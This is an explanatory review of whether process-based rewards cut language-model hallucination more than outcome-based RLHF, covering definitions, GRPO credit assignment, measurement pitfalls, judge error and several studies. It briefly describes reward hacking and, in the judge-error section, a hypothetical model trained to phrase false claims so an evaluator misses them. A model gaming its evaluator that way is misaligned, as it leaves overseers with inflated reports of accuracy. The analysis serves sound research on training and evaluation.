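# Does process-based training reduce hallucination in language models more than outcome-based RLHF?

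## What is being compared

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false. A model may cite a court case that never took place or, when summarizing a document, include a figure that the document doesn't contain. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. Some efforts to reduce them focus on a late phase of training, in which the model writes responses, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring text more probable. The score can apply to a whole response or its final answer (an outcome reward) or to individual sentences or reasoning steps (a process reward). In 2023, OpenAI argued from experiments with mathematics problems that feedback on steps could help reduce hallucinations. People now often say that process-based training produces fewer hallucinations than the standard method, reinforcement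 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

No single number can settle this question, because its main terms each have more than one meaning. "Hallucination" covers several kinds of error, which can appear in the answer or in the reasoning before it. "Outcome-based" covers both RLHF and a newer kind of training that only checks answers and doesn't use human preferences. "Process-based" can mean that a judge looks at each step, that each step earns its own share of the reward, or both. Few studies compare process rewards with RLHF itself. Most of the recent studies compare them with answer checking, so their results are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

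### False answers and false steps

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true. A *factual hallucination* contradicts established facts or has no basis in them. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a response that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone and another that says the construction of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A *faithfulness hallucination* contradicts the source text supplied with the question or goes beyond it. In the survey's example, the source says that the Nile originates in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places the origin in "mountain ranges".

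Faithfulness and factual accuracy can differ. If a summary of that passage added that the Nile flows through Cairo, the addition would be true but unfaithful, since the passage does not mention Cairo. A faithful summary of a mistaken document repeats the mistake. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines factuality by world knowledge and faithfulness by the source text, but notes that some researchers treat the source itself as "the fact", which removes the distinction. A training method that checks sentences against supplied documents therefore targets faithfulness first, and improves factual accuracy only as far as the documents are right.

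Mathematics fits awkwardly into this scheme. Huang and colleagues count internal contradictions as faithfulness hallucinations, such as a solution that correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes x = 3. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a separate term, "reasoning hallucination", for fabricated or unjustified steps, even where the final answer looks plausible. But an algebra error and an invented court case are different kinds of failure, and a method that reduces the first may not reduce the second.

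A model can also avoid false statements by declining to answer, which is called abstention. Some studies report an *incorrect rate*, the share of all questions, including abstentions, that the model answers wrongly. This rate falls when the model gets more answers right or abstains more often.

Measured hallucination rates also depend on whether the reasoning is checked or only the final answer. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and a false step there does not always make the answer wrong. *ContextRL* (2026) documents a case with a picture of two pairs of magnets. The model described the first pair as attracting, with a north pole facing a south pole, but the picture showed two south poles facing each other. It still chose the correct answer, option B. Checking only the final answer would miss this hallucination.

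In hard mathematics, models often reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had mathematics graduate students examine solutions to 146 competition problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for correct answers. The final answer was right for 117 problems (80.1%), while the reasoning was sound for 39.7% of the 146. Just under half of the correct answers (49.6%) rested on sound reasoning, and none of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems did. These figures are not hallucination rates, because the annotators also marked down guesses and generalizations from a few examples, which may involve no false statement. The study also didn't include a comparable model trained on steps, so it cannot show that the reward caused the gap. It does show that answer accuracy is a poor guide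 to the soundness of the reasoning.

### RLHF in three stages

RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions, usually because it has learned from written examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

1. **Human comparisons.** The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for its labeling work.
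2. **Reward model.** A second network learns to predict those choices. It takes a prompt and a complete response and returns one number.
3. **Policy update.** The language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. OpenAI used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

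The link between the first two stages is usually the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write it as

Pr(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b),

where r_a and r_b are the scores of the two responses and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the human choices. In the third stage developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment and the policy can exploit its flaws. Reward hacking is the general name for this: raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

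Labelers in this procedure rank whole responses rather than marking individual sentences as false. They may rank a response lower if they notice an invented date, but may reward its confident tone if they miss the error. RLHF can still reduce hallucination overall. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks such as summarization, where the output should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it was built on. InstructGPT had also learned from human-written demonstrations, in addition to RLHF, while GPT-3 had no RLHF. Neither model was trained with process rewards.

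### Two rewards called "outcome"

The score from an RLHF reward model is a *preference reward*, an outcome reward that predicts which response people would prefer. The other common outcome reward is an *answer-only reward*, which checks only whether the final answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its usual form, a yes-or-no signal from comparing the model's answer with the known one in mathematics, or from running tests on the model's code. Training on it is often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

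Preference rewards and answer-only rewards both give one score per response. A preference reward can reflect anything a labeler noticed, including a false sentence in the middle, but also length, style and flattery. An answer-only reward depends only on the final answer, so it is unaffected by style or flattery, but also by false sentences earlier in the response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as separate stages of modern training, with RLHF mostly shaping style and hard-to-specify preferences while RLVR raises performance where answers can be checked.

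The literature uses "outcome" inconsistently. Lambert reserves "outcome reward model" for a model that predicts whether an answer is correct, while *PSPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) applies almost the same phrase to a model trained on human preferences. Readers who see that process reward beat "outcome supervision" therefore have to check which kind the experimenters used.

### What the judge looks at

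A process reward is based on judgments of individual sentences or steps. These judgments often come from a process reward model (PRM), a network that scores each step given the prompt and the steps before it. To train their PRM, Li and colleagues had people label every step as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1) rather than compare responses. Other methods use a *verifier*, a model or rule that decides whether a step or claim is supported, to check each sentence against evidence.

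A human annotator in mathematics checks whether a step is valid, whereas a verifier with a Wikipedia page checks whether the page supports the sentence. Lambert describes another variant, in which developers train the PRM by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and recording how often it reaches the correct answer. Each step's label is therefore based on final answers. A false remark that does not affect the answer could score well, so "process reward" does not guarantee that anyone has checked whether the step is true.

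A step score is less reliable than a check against an answer key. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards based on a trustworthy answer check are reliable but sparse, while process reward models (PRMs) give denser feedback but can be biased, miscalibrated and open to reward hacking because they are learned models.

### Where the credit goes

Descriptions of process-based training often merge two separate choices, whether to judge steps and which words the judgment will affect. The difference is easiest to see in the arithmetic of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that many of the recent experiments use.

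GRPO samples a group of responses, or *rollouts*, to the same prompt and gives each a reward R_i. It then computes an *advantage*, which measures how much better a rollout scored than the others:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation,

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. The advantage multiplies the update for each token, the word or word fragment in which the model writes. As *DRACO* (2026) explains, a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it alone.

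In an invented example, a model produces four rollouts for the question "In which country does the river that flows through Cairo reach the sea?" An answer-only reward gives 1 for "Egypt" and 0 for anything else. Two rollouts score 1, so the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Rollout | Text | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Nile flows through Cairo. It reaches the sea in Egypt. | 1 | +1 |
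| 2 | The Nile flows through Cairo. It rises in the Atlas Mountains. It reaches the sea in Egypt. | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | The Nile flows through Cairo. It reaches the sea in Libya. | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | The Niger flows through Cairo. It reaches the sea in Nigeria. | 0 | −1 |

The sentence saying that the Nile rises in the Atlas Mountains is false, since those mountains are in north-west Africa and the Nile does not rise there. Yet every token in it receives +1, as do the tokens in the true sentences around it, so training makes the fabrication more likely. The opening sentence of rollout 3 receives −1 even though it is true. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that when the only reward arrives at the end and there is no discounting, GRPO gives all tokens in a rollout the same credit, including filler and irrelevant preamble.

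This is less alarming than one example suggests, because training averages over many rollouts. If the Atlas sentence appeared equally often in right and wrong rollouts, the pushes would roughly cancel, and if it tended to lead to wrong answers, training would suppress it. But an answer-only reward doesn't discourage fabrications that leave the answer unchanged. The push is also larger when fewer rollouts are correct. If only rollout 2 had been correct, its advantage would have been about +1.7, so a lucky guess on a hard question gets a larger boost than a correct answer on an easier one.

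A preference reward changes the values of the advantages, but every token in a rollout still gets the same one. Suppose a reward model scored the four rollouts 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, marking down the second for its geography. The advantage of rollout 2 would drop to about +0.5, which is still positive.

Judging the steps does not by itself change that either. If each true sentence scores 1 and each false one −1, and the average score within a rollout is added to its answer reward, the totals are 2, 1.33, 0 and 0, and rollout 2 has an advantage of about +0.6. The update still reinforces the Atlas sentence, though less strongly, even though the judge marked it false. Li and colleagues' method is similar in that it also trains the policy on a single score for the whole response. It computes that score by multiplying the probabilities that the steps are correct and adjusting the product for the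 number of steps.

*DeepSeekMath* also gives a version of GRPO for process reward, which keeps the step scores separate. It normalizes them across all steps in the group and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the scores from its own step onward. With the nine sentences above, a true sentence scores about +0.71 and a false one −1.41. In rollout 2, the closing sentence then gets an advantage of +0.71, the Atlas sentence −0.71, and the true opening sentence 0, because its sum includes the false sentence's score. Training now discourages the fabrication. But because each sum includes later steps, a false sentence followed by three true ones would get +0.71 on the same scale. Other methods tie the credit more closely to each step or sentence. *DRACO* replaces the single multiplier with one per step. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) score sentences for factual support, add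 the average to the response's reward, and also adjust the advantage sentence by sentence.

The evidence does not show that finer credit is always better. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, judges that uniform credit works reasonably well for single-turn reasoning of a few thousand tokens and works poorly mainly in much longer tasks with many turns. *ProCredit* (2026) tested the effect of finer credit fairly directly, on models that carry out multi-turn tasks, by holding the progress signal fixed and varying only the unit that received credit. Crediting each turn beat spreading the same reward across the turn's tokens by 8.3 points of task completion for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 9-billion-parameter one. In the smaller model, the token version did worse than ordinary GRPO. The same progress signal therefore led to better or worse training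 depending on where the credit went, although these scores measure task completion, not hallucination.

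## How hallucination is counted and what a percentage reduction means

When researchers report that a training method cuts hallucination by 40%, that figure depends on what they counted, what they divided it by, which model they compared with, and who or what judged whether a statement was false. Different choices can produce very different percentages for the same two models.

### From counts to percentages

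A percentage reduction can be measured in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. For example, if a hallucination rate falls from 40% to 30%, it has fallen by 10 percentage points, or by 25% of its starting value. Papers do not always distinguish between the two. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method lowers the rate of wrong answers by 20.3%, but that figure is in percentage points, and the relative fall is about 26%. Relative changes can make small improvements look large when the starting rate is low. A fall from 2% to 1% halves the rate but removes only one error per hundred statements.

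The denominator of the hallucination rate can matter more. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a model gives 600 wrong answers, 300 right answers and 100 refusals before training. After training, it gives 400 wrong answers, 250 right answers and 350 refusals.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 60.0% | 40.0% | 33% |
| Questions answered | 66.7% | 61.5% | 8% |
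| Questions not answered correctly | 85.7% | 53.3% | 38% |

The first row is the incorrect rate. The second row leaves abstentions out of the denominator, as does the main rate in *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests what models know about particular entities. The third row follows *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions whose hallucination rate is meant to capture what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. (Its denominator also includes partly correct answers, though the example has none.) All three rows are calculated correctly, but a reader who saw only the first or the third would probably not guess that the model's answers had become barely more reliable, or that it now got fewer questions right.

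Which of two models looks more reliable can depend on whether errors are counted over all questions or only over those the model answered. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o on the same questions. Haiku was wrong on 19.6% of all questions and GPT-4o on 60.8%, so Haiku looks three times as reliable. But Haiku declined to answer 75.3% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 1%. Among the questions they did answer, Haiku was wrong about 79% of the time and GPT-4o about 61%.

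For longer responses, the size of a reduction also depends on what counts as one hallucination. Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 claims, 4 of them false, and after training writes a shorter one with 10 claims, 2 of them false. The number of false claims per response has halved, but the error rate per claim is still 20%, and the share of biographies with at least one false claim is still 100%. The developer could truthfully report either a 50% reduction or no reduction.

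A stricter count treats the whole chain of thought as one unit, which passes only if every sentence in it does. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, used this count on small reasoning models answering questions about news articles. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 67.4% of final answers were faithful to the article, but only 6% of the chains of thought were faithful throughout. Some of that gap comes from length. If each sentence had an independent 95% chance of being supported (an invented figure), a chain of 20 sentences would pass 36% of the time and a chain of 60 sentences 5% of the time, so a training method that only shortened the reasoning would improve this score. Nie and colleagues also note that some of the flagged sentences were transitional or irrelevant. When they kept only the sentences that mattered most to the answer, 39.1% of the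 chains passed.

A percentage reduction also depends on the baseline. In an invented example, a model hallucinates at a rate of 50% before training, 40% after training with an outcome reward, 32% with the best rival method and 30% with a process reward. The last figure is a 40% reduction against the untrained model, 25% against the outcome-trained one and 6% against the rival. The 40% reduction could come from almost any further training. Only the 25% reduction is evidence on whether process rewards beat outcome rewards, and only if the two models had the same starting point, similar prompts and a similar amount of training.

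### What the common tests measure

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed an influential way to score long text claim by claim. Their procedure breaks a response into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each against a chosen knowledge source. The score of a response y is

f(y) = supported facts in y / all facts in y,

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it responds to. With Wikipedia as the source and human annotators doing the checking, biographies by InstructGPT scored 42.5% and those by ChatGPT 58.3%. An automated version, in which language models did the splitting and checking, came within 2 points of the human scores. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps the same two steps and the same three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact,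 that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself.

FActScore measures only precision. It leaves out prompts that the model declined (14.2% of prompts for ChatGPT) and doesn't penalize a response for containing few facts. Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones, so a model could raise its score just by stopping sooner.

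A claim can also be true even if Wikipedia doesn't support it. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI, a search-based system, that annotators had marked as unsupported. They attributed 23.3% to contradictions visible only at the level of the whole page, often because Wikipedia didn't mention the supposed fact. Another 16.7% were subjective statements, and 10% were the annotators' own mistakes.

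Short-answer tests avoid most of these difficulties by requiring only brief answers. SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues introduced, has 4,326 questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Each has one indisputable answer. A ChatGPT-based grader compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers checked 300 grades by hand and disagreed with two.

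SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard. Their writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. The rate of wrong answers therefore doesn't show how often users would encounter hallucinations in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, for instance because two reputable sources gave different dates. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found incorrect labels, near-duplicates and an uneven spread of topics, and cut the set to 1,000 cleaner questions in *SimpleQA Verified*.

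SimpleQA checks only the final answer, so it misses hallucinations in the reasoning. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that gives accurate short answers will also write accurate long ones. Since errors were more common later in the biographies that Min and colleagues studied, tests with short answers may underestimate how often a model hallucinates in long ones.

The third kind of instrument checks a text against a supplied source. HHEM, a classifier from the company Vectara, scores a text from 0 to 1 for consistency with its source. On its public leaderboard, Vectara asks models to summarize articles and counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. This measures faithfulness to the article, not factual accuracy, and a summary that scores 0.51 counts the same as one that scores 0.99.

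Nie and colleagues also use HHEM in training, where version 2.1 scores reasoning sentences. This is quite different from judging summaries, because a sentence such as "let me reread the second paragraph" makes no claim that an article could support. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports that this version detects hallucinations better than GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, but both models are now several generations old. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes later work at Vectara that responds to the limitations of current detectors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) likewise found that leading detectors fell well short of the best possible performance on a new set of human-annotated examples, and that an ordinary language model acting as judge was competitive with them.

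### What an imperfect judge does to the numbers

Most recent studies rely on a language model to decide which statements are false, and its mistakes do not simply average out. Two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the share of false claims that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of true claims that it flags wrongly. The judge's flags are the sum of its correct detections and its false alarms, which gives the relationship that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out in slightly different notation:

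observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and it checks 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. It flags 180 of the false claims and 80 of the 800 true ones, so the observed rate is 26%. Training then cuts the false claims to 100 in 1,000. The judge now flags 90 of those and 90 of the 900 true claims, so the observed rate is 18%. The true rate has halved from 20% to 10%, but the observed rate has fallen by only 31%.

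Rearranging the formula shows where the rest went:

observed rate = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true rate.

The first term is a floor of false alarms that training cannot remove. Its share of the total grows as the model improves, so the measured relative reduction shrinks more than the change in points, which shrinks only by the factor in brackets, here from 10 points to 8.

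Even a very accurate judge can have this effect. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a paper on hallucination detection, compared GPT-5-mini with human labels on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model and the human labels agreed on 95.3% of answers. GPT-5-mini missed only 0.46% of the wrong answers, but it marked 8.5% of the correct ones as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incompletely phrased. With those error rates in the formula, a true fall from 20% to 10% would appear as a fall from 26.7% to 17.6%, which is a 34% reduction instead of 50%.

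If the error rates are known, an analyst can run the formula backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with the error rates estimated from a sample that people have labeled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates. In the invented example, the correction recovers the right answer, (26 − 10)/80 = 20%. It works badly with weak judges. If sensitivity were 60% and the false-positive rate 40%, the divisor would be 0.2, so a one-point error in the observed rate would become a five-point error in the estimate.

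The correction also needs the right error rates for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of calibration labels across models assumes that the judge behaves the same way on all of them. Training may well break that assumption, particularly when the same judge, or a similar one, supplied the reward, because training then rewards the model for writing whatever that judge accepts. In another invented example, training leaves the true rate at 20% but teaches the model to phrase false claims in ways that the judge tends to miss, so the judge's sensitivity drops from 90% to 60%. The observed rate falls from 26% to 20%, and the developer reports a 23% reduction in hallucination even though the true rate has not changed.

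Testing with a different judge from the one used in training offers some protection. Nie and colleagues scored sentences with HHEM during training and used a language model as the judge in their tests. But two judges may miss the same errors, so human labels on both models' outputs would be better evidence.

Language-model judges are very reliable on short factual answers and less reliable on individual claims in longer text. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), human annotators agreed with GPT-5-mini on 99% of a sample of short answers. On a set of up to 200 items, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview all gave the same verdict in about 98% of cases. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three language-model judges with two human annotators, who each labeled a separate sample of claims from longer text. The judges agreed with one annotator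 on 90% to 95% of claims and with the other on 80% to 90%. One judge, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims that the second annotator accepted as supported, apparently because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement. The two annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labeled in a trial.

The human labels are therefore imperfect too, and some apparent judge errors may be errors in the labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a human review of cases where language models disagreed with a benchmark's labels, and concludes that fixed benchmark labels are a limited basis for judging hallucination detectors.

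### How much could be chance

Even a perfect judge sees only a sample of questions. For a rate p measured on n independent questions, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the one that unlimited questions would give, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A hallucination rate of 60% measured on 300 questions has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The difference between two such rates, measured on separate samples, has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, or 4 points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so an observed improvement of 6 points is compatible with anything from a worsening of about 2 points to an improvement of about 14.

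Ren and colleagues drew only 300 questions from each of their hallucination benchmarks, because reasoning models write thousands of tokens per question, and described the subset as statistically valid. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a 20-point change but not to separate two methods that finish 3 points apart. Using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions would reduce the standard error of a single rate to about 0.7 points.

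Testing both models on the same questions gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them if the analysis pairs their answers. Suppose, in an invented test of 300 questions, that wrong answers fall from 180 to 150, a drop of 10 percentage points, because 45 answers become right and 15 become wrong. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a standard error of 4 points, while a paired analysis, which counts only the questions whose result changed, gives about 2.5.

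When responses are long, counting claims can make a test look larger than it is. A thousand biographies with 60 claims each contain 60,000 claims, but a model that confuses two people with the same name will get many claims in the same biography wrong. The number of biographies is therefore a safer guide to the precision of the result. None of these formulas accounts for variation between training runs, since a second run with a different random seed might produce a somewhat better or worse model.

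### A reported reduction of 58%

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report that their method made Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model with 12 billion parameters, 58% less likely to hallucinate. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. The paper gives enough detail to examine how the 58% was calculated, so the result is a useful test of the distinctions above.

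The method, called RLFR, uses probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Two probes locate factual claims in the model's text and flag those that look false. The model then writes an "intervention", a short passage that corrects or retracts the flagged claim, and two more probes score it. In training, the reward is based mainly on these scores, with additional checks that the passage is readable and specific. This is a process reward in that it judges claims separately, although it grades the intervention rather than the original sentence.

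In the tests behind the 58%, the probes were still running. Whenever they flagged a claim, the model wrote 32 candidate interventions, the system chose one with the help of the probes, and the chosen text went into the response before the model continued. The count of false claims per response, averaged over three random seeds, went down in stages:

| Stage | False claims per response | Part of the 58% |
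|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model writing alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model with interventions inserted | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting claims that interventions resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points come from the model hallucinating less when someone simply asks it a question. The 35 points come from the effect of inserted corrections on later text. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's summary of the work, suggests that an early correction stops the model from building on its mistake and may also make it more careful in general. In the last stage, the response still contains the false claim, followed by a passage beginning with words such as "actually, let me check that".

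Retractions account for more of that last stage than corrections do. Of the false claims that the probes caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%. The probes also flagged about one true claim per response. The original model stood by these claims roughly 30% to 45% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. The 13 points are net of this damage. In about 3% of responses, the interventions derailed the text. In one, the model corrected a detail about a real Supreme Court case, said it had never heard of the case, then alternated between discussing it and retracting what it had said.

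The 58% reduction is measured against the original model without interventions. Adding the probes and inserted interventions to that untrained model already gives a reduction of about 31%. If both models write a single intervention per flagged claim instead of choosing among 32, the trained one reaches about 57%, going by the counts in the paper's appendix. That is a reduction of about 37% from the untrained model using the same system. So for someone who runs the whole system, the effect of the training lies between the 10% and 58% figures. Prasad and colleagues also tried ordinary supervised training on the probes' data, which gave a 39% reduction with interventions and essentially none without them, though they evaluated that model on only one seed.

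Whether false claims are counted per response or per claim makes a smaller difference here. The reductions are in false claims per response, and responses with interventions contained slightly fewer claims, averaging 59.1 rather than 63.6. Before any credit for resolved claims, the number of false claims per response fell by 45%, and the share of claims that were false fell by 41%. When the trained model wrote alone, the number of claims hardly changed, so the 10% reduction does not come from making fewer claims.

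A larger worry is that the same procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, labeled the probes' training data and decided which claims in the test were false. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most labels are consistent "by construction". They spot-checked more than 500 examples by hand, but do not report the sensitivity and false-positive rate needed to correct for labeling errors. The procedure also labels some claims "insufficient information" (11.6% of those in the training data), and these don't count as hallucinations. A model that made more claims that are hard to look up would therefore seem to improve.

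A poor judge can increase hallucination as well as make the measured result less reliable. In an earlier version of the project, the team used Gemma's own written verdicts as the reward, and the model hallucinated more than before. They did not repeat that experiment with the final method because of its cost.

Prasad and colleagues did not train a comparison model with a preference reward or an answer-only reward, so their experiment cannot show whether rewards for handling separate claims reduce hallucination more than outcome rewards do. It is evidence that such rewards can reduce hallucination, particularly with the probes left running.

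## The mathematics experiments behind the original claim

The first thorough comparisons of process and outcome supervision used mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and a person can check the steps. The claim that process supervision reduces hallucination comes mainly from one of them, which OpenAI announced in May 2023. It tested how well reward models pick correct solutions from many candidates. OpenAI did not use step rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions, and it did not count hallucinations. An earlier DeepMind study did train models with step rewards and count cases of flawed reasoning, but its results for step rewards are mixed.

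### What OpenAI wrote and what the press made of it

In the post *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (May 31, 2023), OpenAI wrote that even the best models "still produce logical mistakes, often called hallucinations". By this definition, an algebra slip is a hallucination, so a method that catches algebra slips reduces hallucination. OpenAI added that it did not know how far the result would carry over to subjects other than mathematics. The post does not compare process supervision with RLHF, because "outcome supervision" in the post means feedback on whether the final answer is right.

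The post's opening sentence is more misleading. OpenAI said it had trained a model to set a record in mathematical problem solving "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". Most readers would probably conclude that the model solving the problems was rewarded for its steps, but it was not.

The press connected the work to a different kind of error. In *OpenAI takes on AI 'hallucinations' with new training techniques* (2023), SiliconANGLE cited a false statement Google's chatbot Bard had made about the James Webb telescope, and a lawyer who faced possible sanctions because ChatGPT had invented court cases. It presented process supervision as OpenAI's way of handling such problems. It also warned that the method might reduce performance, although OpenAI had reported the opposite. ITPro suggested in *OpenAI aims to reduce generative AI 'hallucinations' with new training method* that the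 technique might help customer-facing chatbots and image generators, but it also quoted OpenAI's caveat.

OpenAI later defined hallucination differently, in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), as a model confidently giving an answer that isn't true. It blamed training and testing that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. That definition fits an invented court case well, but not a wrong step on the way to a right answer.

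### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They recorded how often each version of the model got the final answer wrong. They also had human raters examine the solutions to 200 correctly answered problems per version and report how many contained at least one wrong step.

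The outcome-based model received five worked examples, generated 96 solutions to each training problem and learned from those that reached the right answer. It repeated this cycle up to five times. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers. The process-based model learned to imitate the step-by-step solutions that people had written for the dataset.

The researchers also trained two kinds of reward model. The outcome reward model was trained on final answers and estimated after each step whether the solution would reach the correct answer. The process reward model was trained on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake, and it estimated whether the steps so far were right. At test time, every version generated 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

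| Training | Chosen by | Wrong final answer | Flawed reasoning among right answers (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only reward | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Answer-only reward | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Reward from outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
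| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Imitation, then answer-only reward | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation, then reward from outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then reward from PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

With majority voting, the model trained with an answer-only reward and the model trained by imitation got nearly the same share of final answers wrong. But raters found flawed reasoning in 19.8% of the answer-trained model's correct solutions, against 11.4% for the imitation model. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The answer-trained model correctly worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled the six to get 12. Because 12 is the right answer, an answer-only reward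 gives this solution full marks despite the false statement.

The fall from 19.8% to 11.4% is a relative reduction of 42%, but these rates cover only solutions with correct final answers. When the answer was wrong, the reasoning presumably went wrong too. If those solutions are also counted as flawed, the rates are about 39% for the answer-trained model and 31% for the imitation model, a relative reduction of 19%. The raters also disagreed a good deal. The low end of each range counts a mistake only if both raters marked it, and the high end counts it if either did. Imitation does better at both ends, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

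One model in that comparison had an outcome reward and the other had worked solutions to copy. The result shows that good examples of reasoning help, but not that process rewards do, since neither model had one.

When Uesato and colleagues used the outcome reward model's scores as the training reward, instead of checking the final answer directly, flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though training used no step labels. The reward model had learned only from final answers, yet its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that such a model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. They concluded that sound reasoning needs either process feedback or a reward model that imitates it, and warned that outcome reward models may imitate it only in mathematics.

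The last three rows of the table are the closest the study comes to testing process rewards in training. All three models learned by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards from the answer check, the outcome reward model and the PRM respectively. Their rates of flawed reasoning were 3.7%, 3.4% and 3.8%. With 200 rated problems per model, the gap between 3.4% and 3.8% is less than one solution. So once the model had learned from good worked solutions, step rewards brought no visible improvement over outcome rewards. (Uesato and colleagues write that every model trained directly on final answers had high reasoning error, at least 12.4%, but their table shows 3.7% for one such model.) The result is weak evidence against process rewards, because a reward model chose the final solutions in all three cases and may have hidden differences in what the models usually wrote.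 The PRM also had very few labels to learn from.

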